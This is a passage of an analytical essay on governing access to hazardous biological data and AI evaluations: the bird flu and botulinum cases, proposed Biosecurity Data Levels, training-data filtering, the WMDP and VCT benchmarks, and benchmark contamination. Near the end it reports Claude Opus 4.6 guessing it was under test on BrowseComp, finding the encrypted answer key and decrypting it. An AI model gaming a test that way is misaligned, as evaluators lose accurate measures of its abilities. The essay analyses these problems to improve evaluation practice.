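In a leaked letter, one of the six, Michael Osterholm, accused government officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the board to change its mind. He wrote that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". The new facts about Fouchier's virus were a legitimate reason to reconsider, and they mattered to the majority. But the board had no way to share the details selectively, so it had to choose between giving them to everyone and keeping them from the people doing surveillance. The vote therefore doesn't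 show that most members would have preferred full publication if a good system of controlled access had existed.

*Nature* and *Science* published the full papers in May and June. The board had urged the government to set up controlled access quickly because it expected more findings that only some scientists should see. In November it proposed four signs that a bird flu study might need special handling: the study would create a more dangerous strain, the harm could come soon, vaccines and treatments would be inadequate, and someone could misuse the findings with little extra information or skill. Its draft report left the design of a sharing system to later discussions.

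### A toxin sequence kept secret

The next difficult case came less than a year later, in October 2013, when a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years. The team had found it in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the team reported that existing antitoxins did not work against the new type. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to publish gene sequences, but it accepted the team's suggestion to leave this one out. The journal meant to publish the sequence eventually (CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*).

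The department first told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. It later admitted this was wrong, and Korch (2014), writing for the government in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, confirmed that it had made no such recommendation. The agencies had wanted the bacterium itself, to test whether their stockpiled treatments worked. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014.

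Other botulinum experts got nothing either. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Hannover, wanted at least part of the sequence so that laboratories could recognise patients poisoned by the new toxin. He says Arnon told him to search the web for Iran and botulinum. Eric Johnson at the University of Wisconsin complained that without the sequence or the bacterium, nobody could check whether the toxin was new.

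The toxin turned out to be less new and less dangerous than Arnon's team had thought. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, after hearing from the CDC that an antitoxin seemed to work. In June 2015 the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that the standard licensed treatment blocked it completely in mice. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older antitoxin, which may have been weaker.

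Withholding the sequence from the public for 14 months was defensible, given what Arnon's team believed. One of the journal's reviewers also thought immediate release too risky, but wanted the team to delay the paper for a year or two and then publish everything. Withholding the bacterium and sequence from qualified laboratories was much harder to justify, because those were the laboratories that could discover the danger was smaller than it looked.

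Keim made much the same distinction in a commentary on the case. He praised the team for thinking about misuse and the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence. But he argued that the team could have sent the sequence to other laboratories under confidentiality agreements, as hospitals and banks do with sensitive records. To prevent researchers from using secrecy against their rivals, he suggested giving the data to a neutral third party or setting a deadline for their release. A third party might also have resolved Arnon's fear that anyone could demand the sequence under California's public-records law. A law of this kind later exposed the list of MegaFace applicants.

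### Five tiers for new data

In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) revived the idea of a permanent system in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a *Science* article proposing rules for the small part of biological data most likely to give AI models dangerous abilities. The proposal grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on rules for early genetic engineering. The technical paper by Bloomfield and colleagues that collects the evidence on ESM3 and Evo 2 is a companion to the article and sets out the details.

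The five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) classify data by what an AI model could learn from it. Their names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Who could use them | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures that show the general patterns of viruses infecting animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Logs, alarms for unusual activity, download limits |
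| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity | The same, plus hardware keys and hidden marks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as spread, severity and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular use | The same, plus a secure platform |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural ones, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance | The same, plus stricter checks such as facial recognition |

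The rules would cover only newly created data. This is realistic, since the history of MS-Celeb-1M and the Duke video suggests that nobody could recall virus sequences that laboratories around the world have been downloading for years. But developers could still train models on everything already public, so the benefits would be small at first and would grow only as new measurements became more important than old ones.

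Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments. Anyone who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would bind private companies as well as researchers with government grants. If Congress acted too slowly, NIH could introduce a first version for the research it funds.

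These are sensible answers to several problems in the earlier cases. Under them, Arnon could not have decided alone who got the sequence, and the NSABB would have had somewhere to send the bird flu details. The definitions are the weak point. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policies for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would do, a phrase they consider too vague. But their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. They intend the board to replace this with precise lists of virus families, data types and quantities, and writing those lists would involve most of the difficult decisions.

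The top two levels also depend on secure platforms, and UK Biobank's leak showed the risk of letting files leave a platform unchecked. Platforms with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive, so the proposal includes public money to build one that small laboratories could use.

No government or funder appears to have adopted the levels, though the evidence is indirect. In May 2026, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) described federal biological data as "fragmented, siloed, and ungoverned" and proposed another tiered system to replace the different agreements that agencies use. The US policy that took effect in July restricts information much less than the levels would.

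### Does a model lack what its data lacked?

The proposal works only if withholding data from a model also prevents the model from gaining an ability, and there are reasons to expect this in biology. The National Academies' *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) treats data as the leading indicator of what biological AI will be able to do, and finds good datasets scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. If good data are scarce, controlling a few new datasets could matter a lot.

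The best-known example is Evo 2, whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. But nobody has trained an otherwise identical model with those viruses included, so it is unclear exactly how much the exclusion contributed to Evo 2's weak results on human viruses.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a different model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing parts of proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some versions on the full collection of proteins and others on collections without viral proteins. They then compared how well each version predicted mutation effects that other laboratories had already measured, using a rank correlation. This score is 1 when a model puts the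 mutations in exactly the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the right one.

Leaving all viruses out of the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124 on 31 viral datasets and hardly changed it on 186 others. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but only 0.071 with the filtered data. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Increasing model size therefore did not make up for the missing data, at least up to 3 billion parameters.

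With a 650-million-parameter model, the team tried removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about one entry in 900. This harmed the model's predictions of viral proteins 63% as much as removing every viral protein and its close relatives, about one entry in 21. The result supports Bloomfield and colleagues' view that rules could cover very little data and still have an effect, although the wider filter's advantage grew in larger models.

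The loss varied widely between viruses, however. Most of it came from a single family, the one that the full-data model had predicted best, and for some other families the filtering made almost no measurable difference. Filtering can't reduce performance much where the full-data model already predicts poorly. ESM-2 is also relatively poor at viral proteins for a model of its kind, and the team trained each version only once, so the sizes of these effects could differ in other models or training runs. Maiwald is also an author of the technical paper on the levels, but this study's results are too mixed for it to read as advocacy for them.

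The experiments also don't test levels 3 and 4, the most important part of the proposal. They left out ordinary protein sequences, most of which are already public and would fall under level 1 if they were new. Levels 3 and 4 are mainly for laboratory measurements of how viruses behave, on the assumption that these teach a model more than sequences alone. There is little direct evidence for that assumption yet, and Evo 2's improvement on COVID-19 variants after further training on sequences alone counts somewhat against it.

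### Filtering the text that chatbots learn from

Language models learn biology from papers, textbooks and web pages, so their developers have to find the hazardous passages among hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is possible by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

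The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter used the same list in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the suspicious documents to a small AI classifier, which kept almost half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

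The unfiltered model got about half the questions right on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. On a harder version, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The filtering still worked after 10,000 steps of further training on related biology texts, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

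These results are encouraging, but the models were small, and the team stopped training the first one once it passed 50% on the test. Failing a test of facts also doesn't show that a model would be useless to an attacker. The classifier's decisions show that the word list removed a lot of harmless science, which could matter more for a model meant to help biologists.

Keeping a fact out of training doesn't stop a model from using it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they had the abstract in front of them. Filtering may therefore do little to limit an AI agent that can search the web, if the information is easy to find. The team points out that a person could read the same page without the agent, so the added risk may be small. A company that runs its own model could also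 make use of this by giving vetted scientists a version connected to a restricted library and everyone else a version without it.

Filtering training data has been less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at removing factual knowledge. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to push into misbehaving, perhaps because they never learned to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Filtering may also be less effective where harmful and useful skills are almost the same, as in cybersecurity.

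Most leading AI companies already do some basic data filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the companies that mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked, so outsiders can't tell how much of this research applies to the models people use.

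A model might also infer a dangerous fact from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question and notes that language models can be surprisingly good at piecing together general knowledge from scattered information. Maiwald and colleagues found little sign of this in protein models, which mostly needed data from a virus family to do well on that family. Language models learn from explanations as well as sequences, so they may have more to piece together.

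Later training can also partly restore knowledge that a developer left out, which strengthens the case for controlling new data at their source. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they had filtered out, and Maiwald and colleagues released neither their models nor their filtered data. Outsiders can therefore read about both methods but have less material for checking them.

### Would the levels have slowed the response to COVID-19?

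*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) tests the proposal against the pandemic. In early 2020, laboratories needed the virus's sequence immediately to develop tests and vaccines. Under the proposed levels, the sequence would have counted as new data on a virus that infects humans, and measurements of how its variants escape immunity would have needed even stricter controls. A delay of a few weeks would have done serious harm.

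Bloomfield and colleagues address this objection in the technical paper. They want policymakers to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, because fast sharing does so much good then. This answers most of the objection, since hardly anyone would be waiting for access during a pandemic.

The exemption helps less in the first few weeks, when nobody knows whether an outbreak will become significant. Someone has to decide whether it is, and the rules would need a default until they do. It would be safer to share the data first and restrict them later if the outbreak proved minor, but that restriction would hardly work once people had copies. The exemption, as written, also covers only the pathogen causing the outbreak. Vaccine developers may rely on years of earlier research on related pathogens, which would still be restricted unless the board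 lifted those controls too.

The exemption would also reduce security, because it would open up data on exactly those viruses that have shown they can spread among people. It is probably still the right choice, since a pandemic that has begun is a much more certain danger than later misuse of the data. But the levels would then protect best against misuse of viruses that haven't yet caused a large outbreak.

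### Controlling the data or the tools

NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a different proposal in January 2026. Its managed access framework, by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, covers biological AI tools, and who may use each tool would depend on how risky it is. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats this framework and the data levels as complementary.

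Controlling access to the finished tool has some practical advantages. It can cover a model trained entirely on old public data, which the data levels would not. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also see how people use it and cut off anyone who misuses it, which the owner of a dataset can't do once people have downloaded it. Most biologists could keep sharing data freely, because the controls would apply only to the tool.

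But controlling access to tools works only if the developer keeps the model's weights private, and developers usually publish the weights of biological models. Anyone can then run a copy without asking. Access controls also don't stop a capable group from training its own model. Data controls could still help in both cases, if the people involved lacked the measurements they needed. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls could even make it safer to publish more models openly, because people who downloaded them would find it harder to add the missing abilities.

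If governments had to start with either tool controls or data controls, restricting access to tools looks quicker for models whose developers still hold the weights. Data controls would be more useful for measurements that laboratories haven't made yet, and they need to be in place before anyone downloads the data. They would also make some models harder to evaluate. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily assess what a model might gain from data they can't see. Whoever ran the secure platforms would therefore need to admit independent testers as well as approved developers.

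## WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test: questions about dangerous knowledge

Testing what an AI model knows about dangerous viruses requires questions about them, and a good set of questions and answers gives away some of that knowledge. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and its partners published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of thousands of multiple-choice questions, after removing the most sensitive ones. In 2025 the centre and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, announced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). They published the results but, unlike WMDP's, the questions were shared only with AI developers and other evaluators.

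### Questions close to the danger

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how somebody might use a language model to prepare an attack, then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The set cost more than $200,000 to produce, or about $50 a question.

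WMDP asks about knowledge close to the most dangerous facts, such as things a person would have to learn first, because publishing the dangerous facts themselves would have helped people who might misuse them. It assumes that a model that knows the neighbouring facts probably knows the dangerous ones too.

Experts could flag any question as sensitive, and the team immediately dropped the ones they flagged. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers also helped the team check the set against US export controls.

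This screening removed 122 biology questions, about one in 13. The team kept them private and used them to test whether the public questions are a fair proxy for the removed ones. Two open models scored about the same on both sets, which is good evidence that the proxy is fair, at least in biology.

The same result helps in judging how much risk publishing the 122 questions would have added. One of the two models had only 7 billion parameters and anyone could download it, so the facts behind the questions can't have been very secret. But picking the right answer out of four is easier than producing it unprompted, and a list of the facts that experts worry about most could still save an attacker some effort. The team lost very little by withholding the questions, since they could still use them.

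According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores well isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. Zephyr-7B got 65.5% in biology and 42.9% in cybersecurity, while the larger Yi-34B got 76.3% and 45.8%. The team compared these scores with random guessing, which gets 25%, and with GPT-4, then the leading model, but not with people. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* drew on later studies to compare models with experts.

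### Training a model to forget

The team published WMDP largely because developers kept their own tests of dangerous knowledge private. Other researchers who wanted to remove such knowledge from a trained model (called unlearning) had no common way to measure whether they had succeeded.

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, CUT. They gave a model one prompt calling it a novice in a subject and another calling it an expert, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. They then trained the model further to minimise forget loss + α × retain loss. The forget loss pushes the model's activity on hazardous text in the novice direction, the retain loss penalises any change from the original model on ordinary Wikipedia text, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving everything else.

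CUT reduced Yi-34B's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above guessing, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. Three earlier methods, tested on Zephyr-7B, removed less of the hazardous knowledge and did more damage to general knowledge.

The method also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need, and it didn't stop people who had a model's weights from training the dangerous knowledge back in. The evidence that it resisted attack was limited. An automated attack got the answers out of the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps and got only gibberish from the altered version after 2,500, but the team tried this with one question from each of two subjects.

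Publishing WMDP let other people build on it without asking. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, could test their data filtering on WMDP and on a harder version of it. If the test had been private, they would have had to wait for its owner to make the harder version.

The team were more careful with the biology papers behind the questions, which researchers use to show a model what to forget. People who want the papers must fill in SecureBio's request form, name their collaborators and promise not to pass the papers on. The check is light, since applicants without an institution can enter "N/A", and SecureBio asks applicants to write in if they haven't received the dataset within 24 hours. But the team were right to restrict the papers more than the questions, because papers selected for their closeness to dangerous knowledge are probably much better training material than multiple-choice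 questions.

### What publication cost

WMDP no longer separates the best models. xAI's 2026 *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model scored 90.0% in biology, 85.3% in chemistry and 90.1% in cybersecurity. Its predecessor scored 90.9% in biology, a difference of about a dozen questions. Epoch AI found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of this kind.

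Contamination may explain some of the rise, since the questions have been online since 2024 and outsiders can't inspect Grok's training data. In biology, Yi-34B scored 76.3% despite coming out before WMDP, so leaked answers could account for at most the 14 points by which Grok beat it, and a larger, newer model would probably know more biology anyway. In cybersecurity, the gap between the two models is 44 points. Models have clearly become much better at security work, but scores on a public test can't show how much of that gap reflects better ability rather than leaked answers.

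The questions could also serve as training data. The KaliBench results suggest that a few thousand examples can teach a model a narrow skill. But WMDP's questions mostly teach separate facts, and its creators chose areas where they thought disclosure was unlikely to add significant risk. Training a model on WMDP would mainly improve its WMDP score. This judgement is based on the content of the questions, since nobody tracks how people use them.

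### A test of laboratory know-how

VCT tests practical knowledge of virology lab work, mainly the ability to work out why an experiment has gone wrong. The questions often include pictures. SecureBio describes the test as having 322 questions about methods that have both good and bad uses. It excludes general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. According to Epoch AI, its creators wanted questions that people couldn't answer by searching the internet, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually gain by doing the work.

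This makes VCT a better test of whether a model could replace an experienced colleague, and also riskier to publish. An attacker can look up much of what WMDP covers, but reliable advice about failed experiments is scarcer, so a leaked VCT answer would probably help an attacker more than a leaked WMDP answer.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that each question has four to ten statements and that, to be marked correct, a model has to select every correct statement and no others. Someone choosing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

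Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the announcement of the test. An expert could get that score while judging most individual statements correctly. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The expert would get the whole question right 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the time. On the same assumptions, a model that scores 52% judges about 88% of the statements correctly. The model still leads, but by about 14 percentage points per statement rather than 30 per question.

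When the Virology Capabilities Test launched in 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. The announcement pointed out that publicly available models had overtaken the experts many months before anyone measured it, and argued for more rigorous testing before release.

### Scores from 2026

SecureBio now does some of that testing itself. In April 2026 it ran VCT on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, and the model outscored every expert who had taken the test. Other results come from the developers. Anthropic reported Claude Mythos 5.1's score in September. Reflection AI, which releases its models' weights, ran a revised version of the test on its model Beam and 12 others. It used only the 107 of the revised test's 279 questions that don't need images, on which experts averaged 21.1%.

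| Model | Who ran the test | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | The test's creators | Original version | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Original version, with images | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Its developer | With images | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | Its developer | With images | 67.4% |
| Beam | Its developer | Revised version, text only | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | A rival developer | Revised version, text only | 56.4% |

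This table does not reliably rank the models. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant for judging risk, which is reasonable when both models score more than twice the expert average. With 107 questions, a score near 52% also has a sampling error of about five points.

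Refusals can also distort the scores. Reflection AI marked any refusal on VCT as a wrong answer, so a model could lose points on questions it could have answered. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a related test about human pathogens. Evaluators therefore try to test models with the safeguards switched off, but the developer has to agree to that.

Keeping the questions private has preserved some of VCT's value, because scores can still rise from 67% towards 100%. But the test has lost its value as a warning, because leading models had already passed the expert average of 22.1%, the score Anthropic treats as notable, before the test was announced. A higher score now shows that a model has improved, but not how much more dangerous it has become.

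Developers have also drawn very different conclusions from high scores. Anthropic isn't certain that its recent models could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, but it treats them as if they could and restricts access accordingly. xAI reported a higher VCT score but placed Grok 4.6 below its own safety thresholds. Reflection AI judged Beam's effect on biological risk to be "Limited" and released it with open weights. These judgements may also rest on other evidence, so they don't necessarily contradict one another, but it would be hard to tell from the VCT scores alone which company was most worried.

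Mueller and Donoughe (2026), both of SecureBio, say in *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk remains an open question. Mythos 5.1, for example, far outscored virologists on VCT, yet in Anthropic's own trials, people who worked with it at length on weapons scenarios found numbers wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, biologists considered that model a meaningful help to experts but thought it still needed human judgement.

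### Who can check a private score

Anyone can download WMDP and run it on a model with open weights. Scores for closed models are harder to check, even with public questions, because developers often test versions that lack the usual safeguards, and outsiders don't have access to those versions. Checking a VCT score also requires access to the questions.

Access to VCT depends on agreements with its owners. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the test is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body for AI developers. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several leading companies. Mueller and Donoughe report contracts with the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and work on biological tests for the European Union's AI Office, so government bodies can also get independent results.

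In its published rules, SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its tests. It also adds canary strings and keeps a holdout set, a group of questions it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the holdout, it was probably trained on the shared ones. When SecureBio runs a private test for a company, it withholds the answers and reports only overall scores, so the company can't target particular questions.

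Some companies get much more than that. Reflection AI marked the VCT answers itself, so it presumably had the answer key, and it had the experts' marking rubrics for another SecureBio test. SecureBio depends on contracts and its holdout set for these copies, much as UK Biobank depended on contracts for the data researchers had downloaded. SecureBio can use the holdout set to detect that a developer trained on the questions, but not to retrieve a leaked copy.

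One advantage of sharing the answers is that it let a developer, Reflection AI, test its rivals' models. Its comparison covers several Chinese open-weight models, so people can learn how those models perform without relying on the companies that made them. The comparison isn't neutral, since Reflection AI was promoting its own model, Beam, but Beam didn't come first on VCT.

Closed models get less scrutiny. In its section on VCT, xAI gives the two Grok scores but not the number of questions or the marking method. The 67.4% it reports is 15 points above the best score SecureBio measured in April. Grok 4.6 may be better, or xAI may have run the test differently. SecureBio could find out which by testing the same version, and a holdout set would also show whether the shared questions had leaked into training.

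SecureBio earns licence fees from some of the companies it tests, charges some for the cost of assessments, and has supplied several with training data and lists of dangerous topics to filter out. SecureBio says that it never accepts funding that depends on the results, discloses its funding in public reports, and doesn't let companies remove unfavourable findings. These are good rules, but outsiders can't examine the questions, so they can't tell whether a disputed answer key is lowering some scores, or what changed when the set went from 322 questions to 279.

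SecureBio could fix much of this without publishing the test, by letting a few independent virologists inspect the full set on a secure platform and publish their opinion of it. It could also release retired questions if experts screened them first, as WMDP's experts did.

### What evaluators should publish

The companies' main guidance on reporting these tests is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025. It sorts information by who should see it.

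| Audience | What evaluators should share |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main results, human baselines, limitations and a harmless example question |
| Trusted experts, companies and agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and how testers improved the model's performance |
| Those responsible for managing the risk | Specific weaknesses that someone could exploit, private test sets, and data used to make a model better at biology |

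Under this scheme, the release decisions for both WMDP and VCT look defensible. WMDP screened its questions for hazards before publishing them, while VCT published its expert baseline and overall results but not its questions.

The advice on disclosing how testers improved a model's performance is more doubtful. Testers may give a model extra tools or train it further, and the score means little to a reader who doesn't know what they did. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that many experts wanted these details made public, and suggests that evaluators could at least publish how much effort they spent, such as the number of hours. Anthropic's experience with its two versions of VCT supports those experts, since even a routine software update changed scores by three or four points.

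Companies don't always publish even the information in the first row. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared their reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, and found every report weak on example questions and detailed testing conditions. A made-up question in the style of VCT would give away almost nothing and would help readers understand what the score measures.

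The Frontier Model Forum also advises evaluators to consider the results when deciding how much to publish. A company claiming that its model lacks a dangerous ability should perhaps show more of its evidence, while one whose model has crossed a danger threshold might publish little more than the overall level of risk. Withholding details makes sense for a working method of getting past a model's safeguards, at least until the developer has fixed the problem. It makes less sense for ordinary scores, because the public would learn least about the models that most need outside scrutiny, and the companies that drew up the advice would benefit from the secrecy.

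SecureBio has a better rule, which is to remove hazardous details from its public reports and state whether the removals materially affect its conclusions. Companies may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't use these requests to hide how a model performed.

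## FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam: keeping questions out of training

SecureBio keeps its virology questions private partly because the answers could help an attacker. The answers to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, pose no such danger, but nearly all of the problems are also kept secret to avoid contamination. If an answer is in a model's training data, the model can repeat it without being able to work it out.

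### How much a leak adds to a score

A leak inflates a model's score most when the test is hard for the model. If a model can solve a share p of a test's questions without having seen them, and has memorized the answers to a share c that leaked into its training data, it will score c + (1 − c)p. When a fifth of the questions leak, a model that can solve 95% of them will score 96%, and one that can solve 60% will score 68%. A model that can solve only 2%, about the best result when FrontierMath came out, will score almost 22%.

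In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had memorised GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They worked at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, and had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from a language model. The new set, GSM1k, seems to be a fair match. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

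Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. The models whose accuracy fell most also tended to be the most likely to generate GSM8K's own text, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But even these models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models lost very little accuracy on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that strong models learn enough arithmetic to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. That fits the formula, in which a model that can solve 95% of the problems gains only about a point from a large leak. So a small gap between old and new scores doesn't show that a model's training data were clean.

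*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts a much starker case. OpenAI reported excellent results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that it had helped create and that most leading developers used. The test has 500 problems based on real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model has to fix each bug, and the evaluator then runs checks the model hasn't seen. The original fixes are all on GitHub, where many developers collect training data.

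OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a contamination check in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one problem when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI did not report the number of such problems for each model, so the results show that the benchmark had leaked but not how much the leak raised any model's score.

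Faults in the test made memorised fixes more useful. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some checks required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that had seen the original fix could supply the name, but one that fixed the bug in its own way would fail.

Those 82 problems are about 16% of the test, so a model that had never seen the fixes would probably score no higher than about 84%. Because the top score was already 80.9%, much of any further progress would have had to come from lucky guesses or memorization.

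Anthropic has kept such tests and tried to correct for memorisation instead. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an AI checker that compares each fix the model writes with the original fix and estimates how likely the model is to have memorised it. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it must be hard to tell memory from skill when the fix is very short.

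### Canary strings, encryption and held-out questions

BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, made canary strings popular in 2022. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that many later tests include BIG-bench's string within their own longer ones, so a developer who searches only for BIG-bench's string will exclude their files too. People who write about AI tests sometimes add the string to their blog posts, which can also keep discussions of the answers out of training data.

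Developers have not dropped every document with the canary string. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced it. A model might have learned it from a blog post, so this doesn't prove that the developer trained on the tests. The evidence that GPT-4 was trained on the tests is stronger. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that an early version of the model recalled large parts of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested.

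Google has chosen to search its training data for the text of test questions rather than filter by canary string. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this choice in a reply to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, arguing that the search also catches copies without the string. That is a real advantage, but the search can miss tests that Google didn't think to include. The same person would have preferred to use both methods, which seems right. Anthropic's case is more puzzling, because its public statements strongly imply that it does filter by canary string.

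Neither method reliably catches a question that somebody has reworded. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) deals with this problem.

Encryption can keep a test out of training data without developers' cooperation. The test's creator scrambles the questions and answers, then publishes the scrambled file with the key and a short program for unscrambling it. Software that collects web pages for training saves only the scrambled text, while a researcher who wants to run the test can unscramble it in seconds. OpenAI now recommends password protection for tests posted online. Encryption prevents accidental training on the test but not deliberate cheating, since anyone can use the key.

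AI agents can use the key too. BrowseComp, which tests whether AI agents can find obscure facts on the web, has an encrypted answer file. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* summarises Anthropic's account of two attempts in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a test, identified BrowseComp, found the code and the canary string online, and decrypted the answers. Another summary, *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, reports that one of these attempts used 40.5 million tokens.

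In nine other cases, the model came across answers in sources such as papers and blog posts. The 11 cases are less than 1% of the test's 1,266 problems, so they hardly affected the score. But searching is getting easier, and a test that lets models browse the web can no longer rely on a published key.

The remaining method is to hold some questions back, as SecureBio does, and compare a model's scores on the shared and held-out questions. Testing a closed model usually means sending questions to the company's servers, so Zhang and colleagues also kept a few extra problems that they sent to no one.

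Comparing a model's scores on shared and held-out questions can miss some contamination. Training on copies of some questions can also raise a model's score on others from the same test, an effect that *Soft Contamination* examines. A developer who trained on the shared questions might therefore do well on the held-out ones too.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

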